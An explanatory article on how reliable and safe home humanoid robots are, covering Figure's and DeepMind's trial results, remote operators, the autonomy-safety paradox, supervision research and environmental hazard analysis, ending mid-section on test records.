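Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules for three household tasks given to a humanoid robot. To tidy up, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most one minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners were within an inch of one another. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth, with one minute for each pillow and each side.

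A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task, and as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. For each task, Figure used one fixed version of the model in all 30 homes. None of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the robot's training data for these tasks.

Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to the Chinese news report *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (凤凰网, 2026). Figure also trained a second model with the same architecture and task data, but without first training it on Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour. That model succeeded in 9% of trials, or 8.3% according to the Russian commentator Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. People record the videos for Index with a phone app and wearable cameras, and the dataset grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, equivalent to 2,100 people filming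 their chores at once.

Both models controlled the robot without an operator, so they had the same operational autonomy, and they performed the same tasks in the same homes. The first model had gained from Index the ability to find a movement that worked for an unfamiliar towel, which is close to Baraka and colleagues' definition of intelligence. It succeeded about six times as often as the second.

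Figure calls the test "zero-shot", meaning the robot had not trained in those homes or with those objects. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that it had already learned all three tasks elsewhere. The result is therefore evidence about new homes and objects, not new tasks. A Helix robot would still need training in carrying tea before anyone could test it on the trip to the armchair.

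Helix 2.5 is still a large advance on Helix 02, which depended on data from the places where it would work. 凤凰网 reports that Helix 2.5 was as successful across all 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 was at a single site, and that it used half as much data to adapt to the tasks.

For safety, the 183 failures matter more than the successes, but the total does not separate them by type. A robot that takes 70 seconds to pick up a toy counts as a failure, as does one that a person has to stop before it hits somebody. Mistakes in these chores were also fairly easy to correct, because a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that a household product would need to complete tasks almost perfectly while working safely around children, pets and hot appliances.

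### Results from factories and laboratories

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a much higher success rate, 96%, in a pilot of Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into physical actions. The model controlled Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each vehicle needed.

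It is impossible to tell how much of the gap between this figure and Helix 2.5's 56% comes from one robot working in a factory and the other in homes, because the robots, models, tasks and scoring rules also differed. In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, says developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. This trade-off would widen such gaps, and a family that buys a humanoid instead of a tray on a rail is choosing the broader range of tasks.

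Success rates also vary widely between tasks that look similar. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports results for DeepMind's preceding model, from July 2026. With five-fingered hands, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, perhaps because the thread must be lined up first. It succeeded 44% of the time at tying a rubbish bag and 32% at a dustpan task. Robots with simple two-fingered grippers did better on other tasks, with 74% for general picking and placing and 90% for precise insertion, so a two-fingered gripper may be the safer choice for a cup with a handle.

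Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved on earlier versions by 30% to 100%, depending on the task. A 100% improvement would raise a 36% success rate to only 72%.

Some well-known demonstrations are reported without a success rate. Figure showed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, without human intervention. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that there is no information about error rates or the number of attempts. Without that information, viewers can't tell how reliable the robot is, because a more reliable and a less reliable robot could produce the same video. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 54% of attempts would be flawless. At 96%, only about 8% would be.

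General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can also control robots. The AI company Anthropic found that the models' success depends heavily on how engineers connect them to the robot. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot.

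Speed is another problem. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, reports that slow model reasoning and limited internet speed cause long delays between commands. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on cloud servers, which adds some delay.

A language model could therefore write an excellent plan for serving tea and still be unable to keep the cup level. Baraka and colleagues allow for this by assessing intelligence and autonomy along five dimensions: perceiving, modelling the surroundings and people, planning, carrying out plans, and learning. A robot can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, and for a robot carrying tea, good planning cannot make up for poor execution. A person may also take over any of the five.

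### Remote operators in home products

Companies can sell a robot before it can do every chore by itself if a person can take over the difficult ones. 1X is doing this with NEO, a humanoid for the home. Market Business News reports that 1X advertises early access for $20,000 or a subscription for $499 a month and says that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or more complicated tasks.

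Suppose NEO can pick up cups but has never used a particular kind of dishwasher. The owner could book an expert, who would view the dishwasher through the robot's cameras and guide the robot through the job. The robot's operational autonomy would fall during the session, and any increase in intelligence would come from the expert.

The term "basic autonomy" does not specify what share of the work the robot does alone. A percentage could also be misleading, because there are several ways to calculate one. Suppose a robot does ten chores of six minutes each, and an operator helps for 30 seconds in eight of them. The robot worked alone for 56 of the 60 minutes, or 93% of the time, but completed only two of the ten chores without help, or 20%. A maker could truthfully advertise either figure, so a family should ask how the maker measured it and in whose homes.

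Scheduled help also differs from emergency help. An expert booked to help with the laundry at three o'clock will not be watching when the robot carries tea at four. A maker can use scheduled sessions to have a robot do more kinds of chores, but cannot rely on them to protect the child.

The operators' work can reduce the need for operators later. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that developers train a model on recordings of somebody teleoperating a robot through a task hundreds of times. Companies therefore have a reason to value sessions in real homes, with their unusual rugs and cupboards. These sessions may also send images out of the home, so buyers need to find out when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings.

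BMW tested Figure's earlier humanoid, Figure 02, in a ten-month pilot at a factory in South Carolina. The robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. BMW installed additional safety barriers and partitions, which few families would accept in their homes.

### What a 99% success rate means

Suppose a robot makes five tea trips a day, and each trip takes 20 movements, such as opening a cupboard, gripping the cup and turning past the sofa. A hundred such robots would make 10,000 movements a day between them. Even if 99% of those movements succeeded, the robots would make 100 errors a day. The table shows what different success rates would mean if errors were independent of one another.

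| Success per movement | Errors in 10,000 movements | Trips with no error | How often one home has a trip with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 400 | 44% | Nearly three times a day |
| 99% | 100 | 82% | About once a day |
| 99.9% | 10 | 98% | About every 10 days |
| 99.99% | 1 | 99.8% | About every 100 days |

Small error rates compound over long tasks, so it matters whether a percentage refers to single objects or whole jobs. A robot that handles each object correctly 96% of the time will put away 14 toys without a mistake only about 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56). These are also the percentages from the Mercedes-Benz pilot and the Figure test, respectively. If DeepMind's 96% refers to single parts, the two robots could be about equally reliable per object. This is only an illustration, because Figure's result combines three different tasks and real errors tend to cluster in difficult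 rooms.

Recovery can make up for many errors. If a robot makes an error in 1% of its movements but notices and corrects nine out of ten of those errors, its trips will have the same results as those in the 99.9% row. Figure says that its robots could recover from mistakes without direct human intervention. But a robot that misses a cupboard handle can simply try again, while spilled tea cannot be put back in the cup, so the family should care most about errors that cannot be undone.

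The success rate also leaves out how much people had to help and whether anyone got hurt. For example, a cautious tea-carrying robot might stop and call an adult whenever the child comes within two metres. A hasty one might keep going and deliver the tea every time, but slightly scald somebody on three trips.

| Per 1,000 trips | Cautious robot | Hasty robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tea delivered, with or without help | 980 | 995 |
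| Interventions | 100 | 5 |
| People hurt | 0 | 3 |

The hasty robot has the higher success rate and the lower intervention rate, but it is the only one that injures people. Its three accidents do not lower its success rate, because a trial counts as a success whenever the tea arrives.

The intervention rate depends on the people as well as the robot. If nobody is watching, the rate falls to zero even if the robot has not improved. A nervous parent might stop the robot 20 times on a day when a calmer one would stop it twice. Figure's scoring rule partly addresses this by counting every safety intervention as a failed trial, so a robot could not score well by relying on somebody to catch its dangerous mistakes. The rule still would not measure the injury rate, which takes far more trials because injuries should be rare.

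DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a method that checks the robot's reasoning while it acts, to avoid hazards. Infobae reports that in DeepMind's evaluations, safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. A 43% rise could take a robot from 50% to about 72%, or from 65% to about 93%, so a buyer would also need to know the starting rate. Even then, the tasks not completed safely could include some where the robot stopped harmlessly and others where it hit somebody.

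### Forecasts for everyday robots

Some service robots are already everyday products, such as robot vacuums, which sell in the millions each year. It is less clear when a general home robot will be reliable enough to carry a hot drink past a child.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions on 1 January 2018 about when robots would reach certain abilities. Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, no earlier than 2026. An expensive product would follow no earlier than 2030, and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Brooks expected a robot that could help older people with several physical tasks, such as getting in and out of bed and washing, no earlier than 2028.

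The first of these dates looks reasonable so far. Figure's test took place in 2026, although testing in 30 homes in one region falls far short of operating in almost any home.

1X's plans are more ambitious. The company says it will start delivering NEO in the US in 2026 and plans to expand to other markets from 2027. These dates do not contradict Brooks's, because 1X can deliver a robot that still needs remote experts. They are also 1X's plans for its own product, so they deserve less weight as forecasts of what home robots will be able to do.

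Experts have also been too cautious in their predictions. The designer of the humanoid test in Scientific American chose tasks that seemed to require a sense of force, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots mastered them within months using only cameras, and the designer admits having "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

Figure's results improved predictably as the company trained on more human data, and Index keeps growing. If the trend continues, better performance will depend largely on collecting more video and paying for more computing. But the trend may not hold for the last few percent. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, told Ars Technica that closing the remaining 4% gap in repetitive factory work would be difficult. Rare errors may also come from situations that hardly ever appear in the videos, in which case more ordinary footage would reduce them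 only slowly.

The disagreement is largely about how fast failure rates fall. Helix 2.5 failed in about 44% of its trials. Halving that rate eight times would bring it to about 0.2%, the level in the last row of the reliability table. If each halving took a year, a robot could reach that level in 2034, and if each took six months, in 2030. Nobody has yet shown that either pace is realistic, since Figure has published only one result from this test. At the 0.2% rate, a family with five tea trips a day would still have a failed one about every 100 days. The forecast does not cover the severity of these failures, which could range from a cold cup of tea to a scalded child.

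## Does more autonomy make a robot less safe?

A home robot that completes more of its trips may still hurt as many people, because its owners will probably let it do more. Matsuzaki and Lindemann, in *The autonomy-safety-paradox of service robotics in Europe and Japan* (2015), argue that makers of service robots face conflicting demands for autonomy and safety. Robots in everyday life deal with untrained users and changing surroundings, so they have to monitor themselves and learn from practice. As they gain this autonomy, the risk of accidents grows and it becomes harder to establish who is responsible for the damage. But emphasising safety makes them less autonomous.

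The maker of the tea carrier could program it to stop whenever anything moves within three metres. In a room with a child and a dog, it would rarely reach the armchair. With a limit of half a metre, the tea would usually arrive, but the robot would sometimes pass too close to a child who suddenly stood up. If the tea scalded someone, the family might blame the maker, the maker might blame what the robot had learned in that house, and both might ask who had changed the settings.

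Engineers had described the problem earlier. Ertle et al. (2010) wrote that service robots need high autonomy to do complex tasks in unstructured surroundings, and that researchers had mostly neglected the new safety problems it causes. They thought traditional passive safety could not solve these problems, and proposed checking safety while the robot runs.

The claim that accidents will increase is a prediction. A simple formula shows what it depends on:

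injuries per day = trips per day × dangerous errors per trip × share of those errors that nobody catches

More autonomy can increase the number of trips and the share of errors that nobody catches, but it can also reduce errors per trip. Total injuries rise only if the increases outweigh the reduction.

### Europe and Japan

Matsuzaki and Lindemann find that Europe and Japan differ in how they understand a robot's agency (its capacity to act) and in what they consider appropriate interaction between a robot and its user.

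In a separate paper on Japan, Matsuzaki writes that the solution there is to obscure the idea that a machine has autonomy. The Japanese approach concentrates on safe relationships between robots and people, modelled on those among people, rather than treating the robot as an individual. Beginners should understand intuitively how the robot works and be able to use it from the first day. The robot should be able to sense the social atmosphere, or *kūki*. A tea carrier with this ability might detect that the child was overexcited and wait in the kitchen, even if the child was outside its stopping distance.

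In *Mind the gaps! EU and the makings of robot autonomy*, Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues describe how industry, researchers and the European Commission built European programmes around autonomous machines. Physical barriers have long separated robots from people for safety and liability reasons. Removing the barriers requires new kinds of control, preferably inside the machine. Rommetveit and colleagues see a contradiction, because machines that are supposed to help people steer society become harder for people to control and understand as they become more autonomous.

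In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a form of legal personality for robots that make autonomous decisions. Robotics and AI experts objected in an open letter the following year. Parliament's suggestion treated the robot as an individual, which the Japanese approach tries to avoid.

Little research supports this contrast. *Comparing the Development and Commercialization of Care Robots* notes that social studies of care robotics have rarely compared the European Union and Japan directly, although both have spent hundreds of millions of euros on the technology. The Japanese approach also does not solve the technical problem. Judging the mood of a room is harder than measuring the distance to a child, so a robot with a sense of *kūki* would need to be more capable than an ordinary one, whether or not people called it autonomous.

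Another proposal gives part of the job to other robots. *Personal Autonomy and Machine Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* argues for checks and balances among networked robots, so that the group regulates itself. A robot vacuum beside the sofa could warn the tea carrier that the child was behind the sofa. This would not help if the robots failed together, for example when the home network went down.

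### The case for more autonomy

A robot that depends on people for safety is dangerous whenever they are not paying attention. In a hypothetical example, two tea-carrying robots each meet 1,000 dangerous situations in 100,000 trips. The dependent robot handles half of them by itself, and the capable one handles 95%. An adult who is watching catches 90% of the situations the robot doesn't handle.

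| | Accidents with an adult always watching | Accidents with an adult watching half the time | Accidents with nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent robot | 50 | 275 | 500 |
| Capable robot | 5 | 28 | 50 |

The capable robot with nobody watching is as safe as the dependent robot under constant supervision, which few families could keep up for long.

Antsaklis's definition supports the same conclusion if the robot's goals include not touching anyone, because a robot that copes with more uncertainties will then have fewer accidents doing the same task in the same home. By this definition, a robot that starts hurting people because its owners have stopped watching it is less supervised but no more autonomous.

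Sometimes no person could help a robot in time. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of NASA's Remote Agent, software for directing distant spacecraft. Signals to and from Earth would have taken too long for mission control to deal with urgent problems. When a cup starts to tip, a service robot has even less time to respond than a spacecraft has in most emergencies.

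A robot that keeps stopping also creates a risk, because the older person may get up and carry the hot tea past the dog and over the rug themselves. A design that prevents one scald by the robot could then cause two falls, and the maker's accident statistics would show the drop in scalds but not the falls.

These are good arguments, but most compare robots doing a fixed amount of work. Bradshaw and colleagues cite Woods and Hollnagel's law of stretched systems, which says that people use any improvement to do more work or to do it faster. A family that trusted its old robot with five trips a day might give the new one 20. Even if each trip were half as dangerous, the robot would injure people twice as often. But some of the extra trips would replace risky ones by the older person, so the household as a whole might still be safer.

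### What the robot can do and what it may do

Bradshaw and colleagues point out that "autonomy" has two everyday senses. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. A robot's self-sufficiency is what it can do unaided, and its self-directedness is what people permit it to do unaided. The article names a typical problem for each combination of the two, and the table applies these problems to a robot carrying hot tea past the child.

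| Can it do this safely alone? | May it do this without asking? | Problem | On the tea trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Burden | Somebody has to steer the robot or approve each move |
| No | Yes | Over-trust | The robot sets off alone and mistakes the child's hand for a toy |
| Yes | No | Under-reliance | The robot could pass safely but waits for approval, and the older person gets up to fetch the tea |
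| Yes | Yes | Not well understood | The robot starts a safe detour, but a parent who cannot tell which way it is going steps into its path |

Over-trust causes the accidents that Matsuzaki and Lindemann predict, because people permit the robot to do more than it is able to do. Under-reliance leads to the complaint that safety rules stop a robot from working autonomously. Improving the robot's ability without changing its permission should not cause more accidents or tighter rules. Much of the paradox therefore comes from using "autonomy" to mean both ability and permission, which a maker can change separately.

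Even a capable robot with the right permissions can cause accidents if people cannot predict what it will do. Bradshaw and colleagues complain about smart machines that cannot report what they are doing, why, or when they will finish. A NASA training course likewise recommends transparency to reduce the problems people have when automation fails. The tea-carrying robot could project the next two metres of its path onto the floor to help the parent see where it will go.

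A robot's ability also depends on the situation. Bradshaw and colleagues note that a home thermostat would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Similarly, a robot that is safe in a household of adults belongs in the over-trust row when a toddler visits, even though nobody has changed its software or permissions.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows exactly what a new robot can do. NASA did not fully trust the autonomous capabilities of its early Mars rovers, so a large team of engineers micromanaged them. A mistake could have ended the mission, so this caution was reasonable as long as NASA was unsure of the rovers' ability, though Bradshaw and colleagues treat it as under-reliance. The maker of a tea-carrying robot is in a similar position, because some of the evidence that the robot should be allowed to carry hot tea can come only from letting it act. The maker could start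 with cold drinks, which test most of the same movements without the risk of a scald, and allow hot tea later.

Separating ability from permission also helps clarify responsibility. Bradshaw and colleagues write that only people are held responsible for consequences, and only people decide how much authority to delegate. If the robot recorded who had allowed it to carry hot drinks near the child, an investigator would at least know whose decision to examine.

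### What happens to the person who is watching

The obvious safeguard for a robot that might fail is to have a person watch it. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments on how well this works for automation in general. They ranked the automated systems in each experiment by "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more of the work at one stage, such as interpreting information, or takes on a later stage, such as choosing an action. They then calculated the correlation between this ranking and the ranking of people's results. A correlation of 1 means that scores rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that they fell with every step, and 0 means that there was no trend.

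| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked and made things worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. One of the experiments, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, used a simulated robotic arm. With each increase in automation, people did better in routine operation and reported less work, but were less aware of what was going on.

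The trade-off was stronger in six experiments comparing machines that only interpret information with machines that also select an action. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure.

On the tea trip, a robot could show the daughter where the child is and let her choose the route, or it could choose the route itself. Choosing the routes herself would make her more likely to remember where the child is if the robot's cameras fail. The meta-analysis therefore recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when taking over after a failure is a serious concern. This advice suits slower decisions, such as whether to carry a hot drink at all while the child is on the floor, because the robot has no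 time to ask when a dog is about to cross its path.

### Students and nuclear operators

Researchers dispute how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. In those four, the correlation between automation and routine performance was 1 for airline pilots, 0 for air traffic controllers, 0 for one group of military personnel and −0.82 for another. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

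The two researchers then analysed an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports that the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and that the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied with five objections:

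- The failure was in a valve of the plant, while the automation that was helping the crew kept working.
- The test of awareness asked which measurements were important, and not what their current values were.
- The operators' own ratings did show the predicted trend towards being "out of the loop".
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
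- It had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve matters most for robots. A working robot can help to deal with a dog that runs into the room, but a supervisor is there mainly for when the robot does not detect the dog, and the nuclear experiment did not test that kind of failure. Still, Jamieson and Skraaning are right that results from students may not apply to trained professionals. The lumberjack effect is probably worth taking seriously when family members supervise the tea carrier, because their training is closer to that of the students. Whether it applies to professional remote operators is an open question.

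Recent research on supervision has dealt more with cars than with home robots. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier findings on drivers who supervise partial automation are mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. Comparable experiments on people supervising home robots are hard to find.

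Loss of skill is even harder to study, because a student who has trained for a few hours has little skill to lose. The concern is still plausible. If the daughter steered the robot by phone every day in spring but rarely since, she will be out of practice by autumn. By then the robot will make the easy trips by itself, so the ones it hands over to her will mostly be difficult.

### Remote operators and divided attention

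A professional operator would get more practice but would be further away. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. In those 1.4 seconds, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 70 centimetres, and a dog trotting at 2 metres per second covers 2.8 metres. The robot therefore has to make its own emergency stops, even with a skilled operator.

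Companies also have a financial reason to give each operator several robots. An operator who looks at ten screens in turn, for three seconds each, returns to each one every 30 seconds. If a child reaches for the cup and the danger is visible for two seconds, the operator has about a one in six chance of seeing any of it. The robots could alert the operator instead, but only when they detected a problem.

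Bradshaw and colleagues describe a US Navy programme that began with the belief that more autonomous machines would let large ships sail with smaller crews. They consider this shortsighted, because automation changes people's work and can require new kinds of expertise. Applying the programme's reasoning to home robots could cancel out the benefits of better technology. Suppose a robot makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 trips and its operator catches 90% of them, which leaves one. A new model makes only five, so the company gives each operator more robots. The operators now catch only 60% of the errors, which leaves two, twice as many as before.

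This is the most believable way for the paradox to come true, because it doesn't require anyone to act foolishly. The company could prevent it by measuring how many errors the operators still catch before changing the number of robots per operator.

### The evidence that would decide the matter

A direct test would compare injuries and safety interventions on matched tasks across four groups of homes. Two groups would get the same robot, but in one group it would have to ask before every trip with a hot drink, and in the other it could go without asking. The other two groups would get a more capable model under the same two rules. Researchers would record who was watching the robot and count injuries per completed trip as well as per hour, because idle time lowers the hourly rate without making the trips safer.

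The test would have to be large. If one robot injures somebody on one trip in 10,000 and another on one in 20,000, researchers would need about 450,000 trips with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. With a thousand robots of each kind, each making five trips a day, the test would take three months and about 70 people would get hurt. No ethics committee would approve such an experiment, but a company with thousands of robots in homes could collect the same data from normal use. Researchers could detect a difference sooner by counting interventions and near misses, which are more frequent, if these turned out to predict injuries.

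Makers do not appear to publish such figures for home robots. Figure's and DeepMind's reported test results do not count injuries or safety interventions separately. Published figures would also need to come with a description of the homes and tasks. Otherwise, a company could improve its figures by choosing easy conditions, as with California's disengagement rate for self-driving cars.

Counting interventions would be the easiest place to start. A company that schedules remote experts presumably logs when each session begins and ends, so it could publish the number of sessions per hour of use. Injuries would be harder to count, because the company would learn about most of them only if the family reported them.

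## Hazards outside the robot's task, and what testing can show

A maker that relies on injury reports learns of a hazard only after it has hurt someone. To deal with a hazard earlier, someone at the company has to anticipate it, and most methods for doing so start from the robot's task. For the tea carrier, engineers would go through lifting the cup, carrying it and handing it over, and ask what could go wrong at each step. This can miss hazards from things that aren't part of the task, such as a dog.

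In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) argue that an autonomous robot must also deal safely with everything it meets, including things unrelated to its task, because it may have to run unsupervised for long periods.

### Mission and non-mission interactions

Their example is a robot waiter in a café. Its designers will expect it to approach customers and put drinks on tables, which are mission interactions. It may also encounter a hole in the floor, a child who is not ordering anything, or a customer's guide dog, and these encounters are non-mission interactions. On the tea trip, the older person, the cup and the armchair belong to the mission, while the child, the dog and the rug do not.

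Design engineers often overlook non-mission interactions. For most machines this has done little harm, because either a human operator steps in or someone arranges the workplace to prevent these interactions, as with a factory's welding robot.

In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones by how they handle non-mission interactions. An automatic machine performs only mission tasks. A machine is more autonomous the more non-mission interactions it handles without human help or prepared surroundings. They expect these interactions to account for most of what an autonomous robot must be able to do, which makes it more expensive to develop than an automatic machine with a supervisor.

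The researchers, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, came to this view while doing something else. They were contributing to ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and wanted to find more hazards for its list. In six sessions between April and June 2011, they went through the tasks of a planned robot waiter with a set of guide-words, which are short prompts for thinking about failures. Their guide-words came from an existing method for computer systems called SHARD:

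- **Omission** and **commission** (the robot fails to act, or acts when it should not)
- **Early** and **late**
- **Coarse** and **subtle** (a value is obviously wrong, or wrong but plausible)

For the task "pick up drink", omission could mean that the arm does not move at all, which delays the order but hurts nobody. It could also mean that the wrist does not reach the right place, so the arm knocks over other drinks.

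The guide-words worked well for faults inside the robot, but the team kept returning to the robot's surroundings. A robot that crosses the café too fast may hit a chair or a child, and nobody can judge how serious the fault is without knowing which it might hit. No guide-word prompted the team to ask what else might be in the room. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that a set of guide-words can look so complete that manufacturers believe their analysis is complete too.

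They found the same gap in other work. One published analysis of a robotic walker that can drive itself across a room to a seated person recorded no hazards from unrelated things in the walker's path. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, later described a more developed method that combines guide-words with diagrams of the system, and reported that robot manufacturers were using it. The method still starts from the robot's tasks and its interactions with people.

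### Surveying the room

Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), the method that resulted from the Bristol sessions, starts with the robot's surroundings. Analysts still need the usual analysis of internal faults, which they carry out afterwards.

The first step is to list what is in the place where the robot will work, using guide-words for kinds of things. The examples below come from a trial about a care home.

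| Group | Guide-words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Terrain areas, terrain surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other features | Corridors, polished tiles, full-height mirrors, artificial light |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface and volumetric obstacles (the last divided into immovable, movable and moving) | Lamps, carpet edges, spilt water, toys |
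| Agents | Automatic systems, other robots, animals, humans | Cleaning robots, cats, guide dogs, children who play with the robot |

Sorting obstacles by shape avoids the need for a list of named objects, which would never end. Dogramadzi and colleagues reasoned that anything the robot's sensors detect must look like a point, a line, a surface or a volume, so these four categories should cover everything.

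For each item, the analysts then describe the normal interaction, work out how it could fail, and write down the consequences and possible safety measures. The measures can be built into the design, such as soft materials, or be active safeguards, such as a speed controller. Where neither is possible, the analysts rely on instructions to users. Each item gets at least one row in a worksheet, and the measures become design requirements. An invented worksheet for the tea trip might begin like this.

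| Guide-word | Item | Normal interaction | Possible failure | Consequence | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear obstacle | Curled edge of the rug | Drive around it | The robot takes it for a pattern and drives over it | Hot tea spills on someone nearby | Lid on the cup |
| Human | Child on the floor | Keep half a metre away | The child runs back for a toy | Collision or scald | Lower speed near children |
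| Animal | Dog | Wait or go around | The dog jumps at the arm | Hot tea spills on the dog or the child | Enclosed cup holder |
| Ambient condition | Low sun through the window | Drive through it | Glare hides the child from the camera | Collision | A second kind of sensor |
| Other robot | Robot vacuum | Let it pass | Each robot waits for the other | The older person gets up to fetch the tea and falls | A rule for which robot goes first |

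Engineers who worked only from the tea task would probably miss the last two rows.

Dogramadzi and colleagues report three trials. In the first, at a workshop in September 2011, four people spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They identified several hazards, including broken glass on the floor and a doorstep that could make the robot fall and hit someone. But they needed the researchers' help to finish and ignored one worksheet column they found hard to fill in. The second trial was about a search-and-rescue robot, and nobody on the team had enough experience of rescue work to be confident about the hazards.

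The most extensive trial was in a 2012 master's dissertation on a robot that guides older people around a care home. The student drew up the list of features by brainstorming, without surveying a real care home, and analysed only some of the features. The worksheet's proposals for a staircase were a downward-facing sensor, a baby gate, soft covers on the edges of the steps, and a care home without stairs.

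These trials are weak evidence for the method. None was a complete analysis, and none compared its results with real accidents or with the results of a second team using another method. Harper and Caleb-Solly report generally positive comments from later workshops, but most of the participants were robotics researchers and students, not safety professionals. Still, the trials suggest that the method makes people think about the room, which the earlier guide-words had failed to do.

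### Whether the list can be complete

The method's developers acknowledge that its guide-words have not been proven complete. Dogramadzi and colleagues call their choice of categories arbitrary, although they tried to leave no logical gaps. Harper and Caleb-Solly add that the list was not derived from first principles, so an analyst has no rigorous basis for claiming to have covered everything.

A category can also include an object without showing why it is dangerous. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. An ESHA list might group the blueberry with a marble as a small object on the floor, but its shape does not reveal that a baby may eat it and choke. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every common-sense rule of this kind that a home robot would need.

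Other hazards arise from the relation between objects. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot drags the pitcher off the table without touching it. Analysts who listed the objects in the room one by one could include the lamp, the cord and the pitcher and still miss the danger.

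Assumptions can exclude a hazard from the analysis before anyone applies a guide-word. The robot waiter study assumed that drinks would come in bottles or lidded cups, and that a hot drink would need no special behaviour. If the maker of the tea carrier copied these assumptions, scalds might never appear in the maker's worksheet.

Harper and Caleb-Solly propose a firmer basis for the guide-words: a formal ontology, which classifies what exists into categories that follow from stated logical rules. The categories should be complete and disjoint, so that everything belongs to exactly one of them. The most abstract layer would separate things that persist, such as the child, from things that happen, such as the child's dash across the room. A second layer would add concepts for a field such as system safety, and a third would add concepts for an application such as assistive robots.

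They reviewed several existing ontologies and found none that met all their requirements, so they chose to adapt the Unified Foundational Ontology, which already has extensions for events, causes and agents. One change would use the philosopher Eddy Zemach's classification of entities by whether they have bounds in space and whether they have bounds in time. This gives four categories that together cover every entity. Another would add boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road, because people and robots may behave differently on either side.

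Logical completeness is easy to achieve at this level, however. "Dog" and "not a dog" also cover everything in the living room, but they would not help anyone think of a child on a wet floor. More specific categories are more useful to an analyst, but Harper and Caleb-Solly expect them to leave gaps. They note that a catalogue of every road that could be built from bends, junctions and straight sections may have no end. They hope analysts will at least know where the gaps are. A maker could then record that it had considered every kind of agent in the home but not every pair of them, and treat the child and the dog playing together as an open risk.

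### What a clean test record proves

If nobody can list every hazard, a maker might prefer to run the robot in real homes and count dangerous failures. If none occur, how much this proves depends on how long the test ran.

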